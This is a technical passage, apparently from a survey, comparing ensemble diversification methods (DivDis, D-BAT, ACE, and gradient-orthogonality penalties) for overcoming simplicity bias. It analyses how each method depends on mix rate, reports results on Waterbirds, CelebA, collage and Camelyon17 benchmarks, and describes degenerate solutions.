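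**DivDis.** Let $a$ be the share of target inputs with A = 1, $b$ the share with B = 1, and $c$ the share with both. The mix rate is $r=a+b-2c$. If the features were independent, $c$ would equal $ab$ and the mix rate would be

$$r^*=a(1-b)+b(1-a)$$

Subtracting gives $r^*-r=2(c-ab)$, so $r=r^*$ exactly when the features are independent. Mutual information is never negative, and there is always a pair for which it is zero. The ideal pair therefore minimizes the penalty only when $r=r^*$.

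The **D-BAT** loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the members disagree with certainty on every target input. A rule and its reverse reach zero loss on any target set. The ideal pair reaches it only if every target input is a conflict input, so the penalty is proper only at r = 1.

The ACE loss is never negative, and it is zero if both heads are certain of their assigned labels on every selected input. When each bound is at or below the true share of its kind of conflict, the ideal pair ranks real conflict inputs first and has zero loss. When a bound selects more inputs than there are conflicts of that kind, at least one pseudo-label contradicts the ideal pair, so the ideal pair has a positive loss, while another pair that disagrees on more inputs can still reach zero. The penalty is therefore proper over a range of mix rates, whereas each of the other two is proper at only one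 mix rate.

#### Unbalanced features

$r^*$ is 0.5 when both features are balanced or when only one is, as in the Waterbirds target data, where half the backgrounds are water. If only 20% of target photographs show camels and 20% show sand, $r^*$ falls to 0.32.

Changing the mix rate of a real dataset can also change how common each feature is, and then $r^*$ moves too. Daniels and colleagues calculated it for the target sets in their experiments:

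| Mix rate r | r* for CelebA (hair color and gender) | r* for MultiNLI (contradiction and negation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Nearly all of CelebA's conflict images show dark-haired women, so in a target set made only of conflict images, 98% have the same hair color. The ideal pair still gives opposite labels on every image, but its mutual information is only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for balanced features. So the mutual-information penalty is much less harmful at r = 1 on this dataset than in the two-feature example.

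The proposition for DivDis does not cover the term that controls label frequencies, and that term can add another mismatch. With a prior of one half for each label, a head that correctly gives 98% of images the same label has a penalty of 0.60 from that term, close to the maximum of 0.69.

### Why a proper penalty is not enough

The ideal pair minimizes a proper penalty, but other pairs can minimize it too. Daniels and colleagues point out that the ordinary training loss is proper. The ideal pair fits the source labels perfectly, but so do two copies of "predict B", so even a search that always found a global minimum could return the copies. A strictly proper penalty would prevent this because the ideal pair would be its only minimum, but none of the three penalties is strictly proper.

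At r = 1, for example, the "both" and "either" rules fit the source data and disagree on every target input, so their D-BAT loss is zero, the same as the ideal pair's. D-BAT avoids this tie if its first member has learned "predict B", because only "predict A" disagrees with that rule on every target input.

With ACE, the number of ties depends on the bound. If r = 0.5 and the bound is 0.1, two heads can reach zero loss by disagreeing on a fifth of the conflict inputs. For example, the second head could follow the ground except in the photographs where the animal is largest. A tighter bound allows fewer of these partial rules.

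Once the source loss is part of the objective, proper scoring is not necessary for finding the true pair under a complete search, although Daniels and colleagues say it is. The definition of proper scoring compares the ideal pair with every other pair, including those that misclassify the source data. Suppose the first member is "predict B" and the second has to be one of the four rules that fit the source labels. "Predict A" has the lowest D-BAT loss at every mix rate above zero, because it disagrees with "predict B" twice as often as the "both" and "either" rules do. It also has the lowest mutual information for any r below about 0.73.

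An improper penalty does harm when it outweighs the source loss, or when a network finds another way to tell source inputs from target inputs. If D-BAT's first member is fully confident, then on an input where the features agree, the best second member keeps the source label only if the diversity weight is below 1/(1 − r). This threshold comes from weighing the source loss against the penalty. Daniels and colleagues say only that they expect proper penalties to work better in practice, since gradient descent is not a complete search.

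### A boundary that turns with the mix rate

Benoit and colleagues tested the effect of the unlabeled data directly. They describe each target set by its "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the unwanted rule gives the right label (1 − r). Starting with the toy task, they fixed the first boundary as horizontal and worked out which second boundary each penalty would produce if the members were fully confident linear classifiers.

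With the mutual-information penalty, the second boundary has to differ from the first on half of the target points. Its angle from the horizontal is

$$90^\circ-\arctan\frac{2r-1}{r}\qquad\text{for }0.5\le r\le 1$$

This gives a boundary that is diagonal (45°) at r = 1, at about 56° at r = 0.75, and correctly vertical at r = 0.5. All three boundaries classify the source data perfectly, so the source loss cannot correct the angle.

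With D-BAT's penalty, the second boundary is vertical at r = 1. Benoit and colleagues argue that at any lower mix rate, the second boundary is the same as the first but with the labels reversed, which misclassifies every source point. They reason that a fully confident member has an infinite penalty on any target point where it agrees with the first member, so no diversity weight can prevent the reversal. But a fully confident member also has an infinite cross-entropy on any source point it misclassifies, so their argument doesn't establish which loss dominates. When the member isn't fully confident, the weight matters, and by the formula above, reversal at r = 0.5 requires a weight above 2.

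The experiments used 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points. As r fell from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT's boundary turned gradually from vertical toward the reversed horizontal. The boundary found with mutual information followed the predicted angles. The mutual information runs trained the second classifier after the first, as D-BAT does. The original DivDis, whose heads find both correct boundaries at r = 0.5, also missed the vertical boundary at r = 1.

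The researchers then replaced the linear classifiers with a small three-layer network. D-BAT again found the vertical boundary only at r = 1, and at lower mix rates its second network misclassified some of the source data. D-BAT's results therefore still depended on the mix rate, even with a more flexible model.

### Sweet spots on images

Benoit and colleagues ran a test on images that joined a digit to a picture of a vehicle or clothing. Digit and picture were completely correlated in the source data. They varied how often the two matched in the unlabeled data, and measured accuracy on separate test images where the two were independent. They scored each ensemble by its better member, so a poor choice between members cannot explain the results.

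D-BAT did best at r = 1, and DivDis did best at r = 0.5, whether its heads trained together or in sequence. At other values of r, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Below r = 0.5, all the methods got worse, and their accuracy approached chance as r approached zero. This decline is unavoidable, because a target set without conflict inputs contains nothing to distinguish the two features.

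The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair color as the label and gender as the matching attribute. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Mix rate of the unlabeled data | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 ± 0.3% | 84.8 ± 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.8 ± 0.2% | 86.1 ± 0.1% |
| 0 | 74.6 ± 0.6% | 73.2 ± 0.4% |

Each method again did best at its expected mix rate, but moving between r = 0.5 and r = 1 changed accuracy by less than two points. Having any conflict inputs affected accuracy far more. At r = 1, where D-BAT's penalty is proper, DivDis was just as accurate. The shift in $r^*$ for unbalanced features may explain this if Benoit and colleagues' target set had an imbalance like the one Daniels and colleagues report. Average accuracy can also hide failures on rare groups.

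#### Changing the diversity weight

A smaller weight may not be an easy remedy when the penalty doesn't suit the data. The main image experiments used large weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis, to show what happens when members fully satisfy the penalty. With a weight of 5, the D-BAT formula predicts wrong labels on source-like inputs whenever r is below 0.8.

Benoit and colleagues therefore also chose the best disagreement weight separately for each mix rate, using labeled validation images in which digit and picture were independent. Each objective still worked best at the same mix rate as before, and larger weights generally gave better accuracy. One possible reason is that a weight too small to interfere with fitting the source labels is also too small to overcome simplicity bias. Adding ensemble members did not compensate for a mismatch between objective and mix rate either.

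Pagliardini and colleagues, who used weights from 1 down to one millionth, give different advice. They recommend smaller weights when the target data are close to the source data, because the first member may then already be right on much of the target set, and a large weight would push the second into errors. The formula alone cannot explain a weight as small as one millionth, since it allows weights up to 1.1 even at r = 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues also point to network size, because larger networks can more easily disagree in ways unrelated to the source task. They used their smallest weight with a ResNet-50 on Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals.

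A method can still work at values of r other than the one where it works best. For example, D-BAT's original gain on images that join digits to vehicles came from a target set with r = 0.5.

### The same sweep with ACE

Daniels and colleagues repeated this kind of test with all three penalties. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0 on six datasets with complete correlation: the four-cluster toy task, two sets of joined images, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. ACE again had bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. They mainly measured how much accuracy on both features improved over ordinary training, averaged over the datasets and three random seeds.

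The results broadly followed the propositions. ACE did better than the other methods when its bound was valid and fairly tight, and the accuracy of DivDis and D-BAT varied with the mix rate. Their validation loss also predicted test error well only when the mix rate was close to the one the penalty implies. At other mix rates, a lower loss was weak evidence that the members had learned the two features.

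Two results fit this pattern less well. On the three natural datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had the best or nearly the best worst-group accuracy at every mix rate tested, including 0.1 and 0.25, where the bound is false and the penalty is not proper. Raising the bound gradually during training probably helps. The mix rate also cannot explain why DivDis was more accurate on the intended feature than on the other one on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though ordinary training favors the other feature and the mutual-information penalty treats both alike.

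The comparison with D-BAT is also less reliable than the comparison across ACE's own bounds. The researchers tuned each diversity weight at the dataset's default mix rate, usually near 0.5, and kept it for the rest of the sweep. In early trials, the best settings had changed little with the mix rate, but the researchers also say D-BAT's best weight should depend on it. A fixed weight could therefore exaggerate D-BAT's sensitivity to the mix rate.

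### Choosing the unlabeled data

Lee and colleagues also report accuracy at different "mix ratios", but their ratio describes the labeled source data. At a ratio of 0 the source data are completely correlated, and at 1 they have the same distribution as the target data. The experiment varied this ratio on digits joined to vehicles and kept the target set uncorrelated, at r = 0.5, where the mutual-information penalty is proper. It therefore shows how DivDis performs as labeled conflict inputs become available, but doesn't test a change in the unlabeled data.

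The Waterbirds target data also has a mix rate of about 0.5 by design, so this benchmark favors DivDis too. Unlabeled data from ordinary use may contain far fewer conflict inputs, and the people collecting it may not know how many.

In an experiment on chest X-rays, Lee and colleagues adjusted the target set by selecting unlabeled images so that half showed a chest drain. This makes $r^*$ 0.5 however common the disease is, though the actual mix rate can still differ. DivDis then distinguished patients who had the disease but no drain from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ordinary training. The selection required knowing which images showed a drain, and in many applications nobody will have identified the unwanted feature in advance.

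Benoit and colleagues suggest either collecting unlabeled data with a suitable mix rate or combining several penalties based on an estimate of that rate. Both options require information about the conflict inputs, as ACE's bound does. The estimate also has to be relative to the rule the first member learned, so a target set that suits D-BAT with one network architecture may not suit it with another.

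## Orthogonal input gradients

Any penalty on target predictions can fail when the target set has too few or too many conflict inputs. A penalty on input gradients avoids this problem because it compares the members' gradients at the source inputs and needs no target data. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea into a method called local independence training.

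### From a small step to a squared cosine

Let $f$ and $g$ be the output scores of two members before conversion to probabilities, and let $x$ be a source input. Suppose that a small step from $x$ in the direction that raises $g$ fastest leaves $f$ unchanged. The two members are then locally independent at $x$. To measure how far a pair is from this condition, Ross and colleagues use the average squared change in $f$:

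$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_g)-f(x))^2\big]$$

Here $x_g$ is the point near $x$ where $g$ is highest. Finding that point exactly would require a separate search for every input, but a short derivation avoids the search:

1. A function rises fastest along its gradient, so for a small number $\varepsilon$, $x_g\approx x+\varepsilon\nabla g(x)$.
2. Near $x$, $f$ is almost linear, so $f(x_g)-f(x)\approx\varepsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)$.
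3. The squared change is therefore proportional to $(\nabla f\cdot\nabla g)^2$.
4. Dividing by the squared lengths of both gradients leaves the squared cosine of the angle between them.

The penalty in the training loss is

$$P(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\cos^2(\nabla f(x),\nabla g(x))\big]$$

where $S$ is the source distribution. It is 0 when the gradients are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. Because of the division in step 4, a member can't lower its penalty just by making its output flatter.

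The same formula follows from a statistical argument. Add Gaussian noise to $x$, with the same small variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The resulting changes in $f$ and $g$ are approximately $\nabla f\cdot e$ and $\nabla g\cdot e$, where $e$ is the noise. Both are Gaussian, their covariance is $\sigma^2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g$, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Their mutual information is

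$$-\tfrac12\ln\big(1-\cos^2(\nabla f,\nabla g)\big)$$

Two changes that are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated are also independent, so orthogonal gradients make the members' responses to the noise independent.

| Angle between gradients | Cosine | Squared cosine | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
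| 120° | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | unlimited |

DivDis also minimizes mutual information, but between two heads' labels for a set of target photographs. Here the variation comes from artificial noise around a single source input. That noise changes the input in every direction, including those in which real inputs never vary.

### Two linear classifiers

The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, which is the same at every input. Two linear classifiers are therefore locally independent exactly when their decision boundaries are perpendicular.

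In Lee and colleagues' toy task, the two classes fill diagonally opposite quarters of a square, so any line that separates them passes through the center and runs between horizontal and vertical. Two such lines are perpendicular only if one is horizontal and the other vertical, so the source labels and the gradient penalty together leave only the intended pair of linear rules. DivDis needs a mix rate of 0.5 to find this pair and D-BAT needs a mix rate of 1, but the mix rate doesn't matter for the gradient penalty.

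The gradient penalty can also reject a pair that D-BAT's loss accepts. In the two-feature example, a linear classifier can implement the "both" rule with the score A + B − 1.5 and the "either" rule with A + B − 0.5. These rules disagree on every conflict input, so at r = 1 their D-BAT loss is as low as the ideal pair's. Their gradients are identical, however, so their squared cosine is 1. (A nonlinear network could give the same labels with other gradients, so this protection isn't guaranteed.)

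These results depend on the coordinates. Gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if the first coordinate is measured in units half as large, they become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a squared cosine of 0.36. Ross and colleagues recommend standardizing the inputs first, but that doesn't help if the features don't lie along perpendicular directions. If feature A is the horizontal coordinate and feature B lies along a diagonal, "predict A" and "predict B" have a squared cosine of 0.5, and the penalty is lower for some other pair.

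### Tests on tables and patient records

Ross and colleagues tested the method on five standard tabular datasets, using small networks with one hidden layer. In one test, they trained on the half of the data closest to the average input and tested on the half farthest away. Networks that differed only in their random seed reached an AUROC of 0.92 on a mushroom dataset and 0.87 on radar data, and the method raised both to 0.96. On the other three datasets, it changed AUROC by at most 0.01. With an ordinary random split, the largest gain was 0.03.

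The researchers also predicted deaths in hospital from the records of about a million patient visits. With all the data, local independence training and random seeds both had an AUROC of 0.750, and the diversity weight selected in validation was the smallest one tested. With 1,000 training examples, local independence training reached 0.711, random seeds 0.684 and the best other method 0.697. The researchers suggest that more prediction rules fit the data when a dataset is small or selective, so training ensemble members to differ helps more.

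The members' gradients also helped with interpretation. High creatinine is a sign of kidney failure, but normally trained networks associated it with slightly lower mortality, which confused two intensive-care clinicians. In a pair trained with the penalty, one member associated high creatinine with higher mortality, as expected. The difference showed that creatinine carried some of the same information as other measures of kidney function, which had hidden its role in the normally trained networks.

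None of these datasets had a known shortcut that matched every training label, so they don't test whether the penalty can overcome simplicity bias.

### The dot-product version

Teney and colleagues arrived at a similar penalty separately and used it against simplicity bias in 2021. For two members $g_1$ and $g_2$, it is the dot product

$$\nabla g_1(h)\cdot\nabla g_2(h)$$

summed over all pairs of members and all training inputs. Here $h$ is either the image itself or a set of features from a shared extractor, and each gradient is that of the member's highest predicted score.

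Their argument concerns predictions away from the training data. If $h_0$ is a training input and $h$ is a nearby test input, then

$$g_i(h)\approx g_i(h_0)+(h-h_0)\cdot\nabla g_i(h_0)$$

The training labels make the first term nearly the same for every member. Two members' predictions therefore differ by about $(h-h_0)\cdot(\nabla g_1-\nabla g_2)$, which grows with distance from the training input. The squared length of the gradient difference is

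$$\|\nabla g_1\|^2+\|\nabla g_2\|^2-2\,\nabla g_1\cdot\nabla g_2$$

For gradients of fixed length, lowering their dot product makes the predictions diverge faster, but a step at right angles to both gradients does not make them diverge.

#### Orthogonal or opposed gradients

The published dot product is not squared, although later papers describe the method as an orthogonality constraint. It keeps falling as the angle between the gradients passes 90°, so minimizing it favors opposed gradients over orthogonal ones. This fits the Taylor argument, since opposed gradients of a given length differ the most. The preference for opposition resembles D-BAT's, whereas the squared cosine favors independence, much as DivDis does.

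In the two-feature example, two linear members could have weights (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1) on A and B. The dot product of these weights is −1.6, compared with 0 for the ideal pair. The members give the same labels as the ideal pair if their boundaries lie midway between the two source inputs. But each member treats one feature as evidence against the label that feature predicts in the source data. Its score is only 0.1 from the boundary on source inputs, compared with 0.9 on conflict inputs.

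Multiplying all the weights by ten lowers the source loss and changes the dot product to −160. If the penalty uses scores that have not been converted to probabilities, nothing in the objective limits this growth. Teney and colleagues normally used probabilities, whose slopes shrink as a member becomes more confident. They found that unconverted scores seemed to work equally well, at least in training runs of fixed length.

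The method may not depend on opposed gradients. The researchers also tried replacing each entry of the gradients with its absolute value, or keeping only the positive entries. With either change, the dot product can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two members respond to different parts of the input. Both versions performed about as well as the original. Squaring each entry, which is different from squaring the dot product, failed completely. A cosine-based version worked no better than the plain dot product.

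#### The cost of second derivatives

The loss contains derivatives with respect to the input, so each training step has to differentiate those derivatives with respect to the weights. Ross and colleagues found that this made training take about 1.5 times as long as training independent networks. ReLU and similar units worked well, but sigmoid and tanh units gave inconsistent results.

Teney and colleagues limited the computation by training small classifiers, often on features from a large frozen network, and ran all their experiments on one laptop. The number of pairs to compare grows from 28 with 8 members to 4,560 with 96.

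### Collages with 8 to 96 members

The main test used the four-block collages on which independently seeded networks had learned only the digits. The table shows the best member's accuracy on each block when Teney and colleagues added the dot-product penalty. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Members | MNIST (digits) | SVHN (house numbers) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
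| 8 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| 32 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| 96 | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only this block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The members specialized. In a collection of 32, the best member on house numbers had 79.3% accuracy there but 51.0% on digits. Clothing and objects needed more members than house numbers did, partly because many members still relied on the easier blocks. The dip at 16 members is within the variation between runs, which reached 10 points on house numbers.

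These networks worked directly on pixels and used no target data in training. But choosing the best member for each block required labeled test images, and a collection of 96 offers many more candidates than a collection of 8.

### Two pixels that carry the same information

Why should a task with four useful blocks need dozens of members? Part of the answer is that orthogonal gradients don't guarantee different predictions.

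Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness in real images. Member 1 predicts from the first pixel and member 2 from the second. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both the squared cosine and the dot product are zero. Yet the members give identical predictions on any target set of real images. Gaussian noise makes the members look independent because it can brighten one pixel without the other.

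With $n$ copies of the same information, $n$ members can have mutually orthogonal gradients and still all follow the same rule. Neighboring pixels are often close to being copies, though rarely exact ones. Teney and colleagues saw this when they trained members one after another. Each new member used another pixel of the digit, and none moved to a different block, even in very large collections. Training all members at once worked better, whereas *Agree to Disagree* reports the opposite for D-BAT.

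Ross and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2019. They built a dataset whose points lie on a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The ordinary penalty produced decision boundaries that differed only slightly along the surface. When they projected each gradient onto the surface before applying the penalty, the boundaries became as different as possible.

In the two-pixel case, projection lets the penalty detect the duplicate. Real images vary only along the direction (1, 1), in which both pixels brighten together. Projecting onto that direction turns both gradients into (0.5, 0.5), which raises their squared cosine from 0 to 1.

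### Gradients along directions found in the data

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, made this idea work for image classifiers. They assume that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, called the data manifold. Projecting gradients strictly onto an estimate of that surface failed in their early experiments with nonlinear classifiers. They instead kept the squared cosine on the full gradients and added a second penalty for each member:

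$$\big\|\mathrm{proj}(\nabla f(x))-\nabla f(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}$ is the projection onto the estimated surface at $x$, so the penalty measures how much of a gradient points along directions where real images don't vary.

In the two-pixel case, a member that uses only the first pixel has a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is zero only if the member weights both pixels equally. Two members that did this would have parallel gradients, and so the maximum squared cosine. One of them therefore has to use some other pattern in the images to keep both penalties low.

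#### The return of unlabeled data

The method has to learn the surface from examples, and source data may not be enough. In the two-feature example, A and B are equal in every source input, just like the two pixels. A surface estimated from those inputs would contain only the direction in which A and B change together, so "predict A" and "predict B" would look like duplicates. Real photographs are more informative, because individual cows and patches of grass vary separately even when every cow stands on grass.

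Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad recommend using unlabeled data of the kind expected at test time. For the collages, they used the training and test images together, which covered every combination of the four blocks. The method therefore loses one of the main advantages of gradient penalties. Unlike DivDis or D-BAT, it uses the unlabeled images only to learn directions, so its objective doesn't imply any particular share of conflict inputs.

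They estimated the surface using either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which the images vary most, or a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The table compares the results using the best member's score on each block, averaged over all four blocks.

| Method | Members | House numbers | Objects | Average |
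|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared cosine | 8 | 50.4% | 50.2% | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 58.1% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
| Dot product | 8 | 53.5% | 50.5% | 64.2% |
| Dot product | 128 | 84.9% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and surface penalty, PCA | 8 | 69.8% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
| Squared cosine and surface penalty, VAE | 8 | 85.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| Same, with fine-tuning | 8 | 90.9% | 67.4% | 84.8% |

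Without the surface penalty, members often relied on one or a few pixels, as expected from the two-pixel case. Adding the penalty led them to respond to whole regions of the image, even though the networks had no built-in preference for neighboring pixels. Eight members trained with the penalty did better than 1,024 trained with the squared cosine alone.

Fine-tuning assigns each pixel to the member with the largest gradient at that pixel, then trains each member further on its assigned pixels without either penalty. This raised average accuracy by 8.6 points, close to the 85.5% reached by networks trained on data where only the tested block predicted the label. Some of the earlier shortfall therefore came from the penalties reducing accuracy, not from members missing a feature.

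The estimated surface had about 24 dimensions, so at most 24 gradients within it can be mutually orthogonal. Ensembles of 4 to 24 members gave good results, and larger ones did worse, as expected from this limit.

Eight members trained with the dot product alone scored 53.5% on house numbers here, but 82.1% in the 2021 paper and 70.0% when Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method. Results from small ensembles therefore depend heavily on implementation details.

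Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad also applied the method to yes-or-no questions about photographs, using 2,048 features from a frozen network. The squared cosine alone wasn't enough with so many features, but adding the surface penalty slightly improved accuracy on all test sets. In one example, three members gave the same wrong answer to a question about whether a man was wearing glasses, although they relied on different parts of the photograph.

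### Projecting out the first member's directions

OrthoP (orthogonal projection) removes the input directions that the first member uses, instead of penalizing the second member for using them. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) train one network, find the main directions in its first-layer weights, and delete those directions from every input. They then train a second network on what remains. This requires no target data, diversity weight or second derivatives.

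The method provably works in an idealized case where the features are independent given the label and only one of them separates the classes linearly. A very wide network with one hidden layer learns only that feature, and after projection the second network can use only the others.

They tested the method on features from a frozen image network. On Waterbirds, the correlation between the two members' scores within each class fell from 0.997 for independent training to 0.938. On images that join digits to cars or trucks, it fell from 0.998 to 0.787. Averaging the two members also made predictions more robust to noise added to the features. But the correlations remained high, and robustness to noise doesn't show that the second member learned the bird or the vehicle.

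OrthoP also has the two-pixel problem. If the first member relies on one pixel, projection removes that pixel but not its copy, so the second member can use the copy.

### Comparisons with penalties on predictions

Most direct comparisons come from Lee and colleagues, who developed DivDis and had an interest in the result. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, who had the opposite interest, had predicted that neither DivDis nor D-BAT would do well on the collages, because both trained only two models and the task has four features. Lee and colleagues responded by testing DivDis with four heads. They also ran their own version of the 2021 dot-product method, and they thank Teney for help in reproducing the collage experiments. The target set for DivDis was unlabeled collages in which the four blocks varied independently.

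| Method | Image size | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, 8 separate members | 16 × 16 | 99.5% | 70.0% | 56.3% | 50.9% |
| Dot product, 16 separate members | 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| Dot product, 16 members with shared layers | 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 16 × 16 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
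| Dot product, 16 separate members | 32 × 32 | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 32 × 32 | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

On small images, four DivDis heads did better than eight separate members. Sixteen members matched DivDis on clothing and did better on house numbers and objects. DivDis was much smaller, with 3,496 parameters compared with 54,304 for the 16 members. DivDis never got far above chance on objects, so the prediction that it would miss features was partly right. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the dot-product method does better on the original collages when it uses up to 96 members.

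The dot-product method failed when members shared all layers except the last, and doubling the number of members to 32 didn't help. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad describe one way this can happen when a gradient penalty also trains a shared feature extractor. The extractor can copy one feature into several channels, and each member can then use a different copy. This is like the two-pixel case, except that the network creates the duplicates. Copying a feature doesn't lower the DivDis penalty, because heads that use different copies still give the same predictions on target inputs.

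The method also failed on 32 × 32 images, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to the number of input dimensions. The larger collage has 256 pixels in the digit block instead of 64, which makes it easier for two members' gradients to be orthogonal within that block. The squared cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages $1/n$, so two members that respond to unrelated patterns of digit pixels would average 0.016 on the small images and 0.004 on the large ones. Both members could therefore rely entirely on the digit with almost no penalty. The comparison did not include the 2022 surface penalty, which addresses this weakness.

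Lee and colleagues also tested the dot-product method on Waterbirds with complete correlation between bird type and background. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, about the same as independent training and 49 points below DivDis. Every method had two members, far fewer than the dot-product method normally uses, and only DivDis had unlabeled photographs in which bird and background conflicted. The result shows that two members and source data were not enough here, but it is weaker evidence about which penalty is better when both methods have the same information.

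#### Tissue images from new hospitals

On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, Lee and colleagues compared DivDis's accuracy of 90.4% with the 82.5% that Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad had reported for their gradient method. The figures come from separate experiments. The gradient method trained only linear classifiers on features from a frozen network, whereas DivDis also trains its feature extractor.

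Ordinary training on the same frozen features gave 68.4%. With the gradient method, the squared cosine raised this to 74.6%, and restricting gradients to PCA directions raised it to 81.6%. Fine-tuning and combining members added the last 0.9 points. For these linear classifiers, strict projection worked better than the softer penalty when both used PCA. All these figures assume the user picks the best member for the test hospital. Results also depended strongly on which frozen network supplied the features.

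D-BAT reached 88.8% with unlabeled images from the validation hospital, the same source DivDis used. Both methods that penalize predictions therefore scored higher than the gradient method, but neither result isolates the effect of the penalty.

#### D-BAT's objection and the dominoes

*Agree to Disagree* objects to the 2021 dot-product method's use of frozen feature extractors, which may already have discarded a feature. This objection doesn't apply to the collages, where the members take pixels directly as input. On Camelyon17, the frozen features contained useful information that the original classifier hadn't used, but the objection could still explain part of the gap to DivDis.

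The D-BAT paper also argues that D-BAT needs far fewer members than the dot-product method. With two members, D-BAT reached 73.3% accuracy on the car-or-truck half of the dominoes images, while the best of 96 members trained with the dot product reached 61.7% on the car-or-truck block of the collages. But the collages shrink each photograph to 8 × 8 gray pixels, and a network trained on collages in which only that block predicted the label reached 68.7%. D-BAT also used unlabeled dominoes in which the digit and the vehicle varied independently, while the dot-product method used only source data.

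## Members that disagree without learning a new feature

Members trained with a penalty on their predictions can give different answers without any of them learning a new feature. Conversely, members with orthogonal gradients can still follow the same rule by using redundant pixels.

Fitting the source labels prevents one member from being the exact opposite of another on every input, and DivDis has a term that penalizes heads that give every input the same label. These safeguards do not prevent four other degenerate solutions. In each example below, the first member is "predict B", which classifies by the ground, and the second should learn to recognize the animal.

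### Reversing the answer on target inputs

Suppose one camera took the source photographs and another took the target photographs, and the network can tell the cameras apart. The second member can predict B for photographs from the source camera and the opposite of B for photographs from the target camera. It then fits every source label and disagrees with the first member on every target input without using the animal.

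D-BAT's loss is almost zero for the reversing pair at every mix rate r, so when r is below 1 it is lower than for the ideal pair. The mutual-information penalty is at its maximum of one bit for the reversing pair, so it rules that pair out. ACE doesn't distinguish between the two pairs when its bound is valid, because both can meet the bound with no loss. If the bound is too high, only the reversing pair can meet it.

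At r = 0.5, each member of this pair is right on half of the target data, no better than chance. At r = 1, target accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because every target photograph is a conflict input. The opposite of B is then always A, so the second member labels the whole target set correctly. But if the second camera photographs a cow on grass, that member labels it a camel.

*Agree to Disagree* acknowledges this limitation. A bad choice of unlabeled data can introduce an extra shortcut, and D-BAT does not promote diverse features when telling the training data from the unlabeled data is easier than learning those features. For the same reason, the paper recommends using smaller diversity weights with larger networks.

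Reducing the weight on the disagreement penalty may not prevent a member from simply reversing its predictions on the unlabeled data. The weight sets the trade-off between the source loss and the penalty on inputs that occur in both datasets. If the network can separate the datasets perfectly, there are no such inputs, and the reversing member minimizes both terms at any positive weight. A small weight can then only make gradient descent less likely to reach that solution.

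Daniels and colleagues found a related problem on standard Waterbirds. When they selected D-BAT checkpoints by total validation loss, which includes disagreement on held-out target images, the results were extremely poor. They suspect that D-BAT can overfit the disagreement loss. Memorizing individual images would not lower the loss on held-out ones, so the members probably used something that carried over to new target images. But a member that gave up some source accuracy for more disagreement would produce the same result.

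They expect more trouble in measurement tampering detection, where the untrusted data are also harder than the trusted data. Difficulty can then play the same role as the camera in the example, so members can disagree consistently even where the intended concepts agree.

### Undecided heads

A head can also fit the source labels confidently and give every target input a probability of 0.5. Its label then carries no information about any other head's label, so the mutual information is zero. If the prior for each label is one half, the term that prevents single-label collapse is also zero, because the head's average prediction matches the prior. For any other prior, both terms are zero if the head outputs that prior on every target input. DivDis therefore gives such a head the lowest possible penalty at every mix rate.

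If the second member is undecided, D-BAT's loss is 0.69 on each target input. At a confidence of 0.99, the ideal pair has a lower loss only if r is above 0.83. But 0.69 is not the minimum, and if the first member is confident, the gradient keeps pushing the second toward the opposite label. ACE rules out undecided heads on the inputs it selects, because it trains heads to match pseudo-labels confidently there. On other inputs, a head can remain undecided without increasing the loss.

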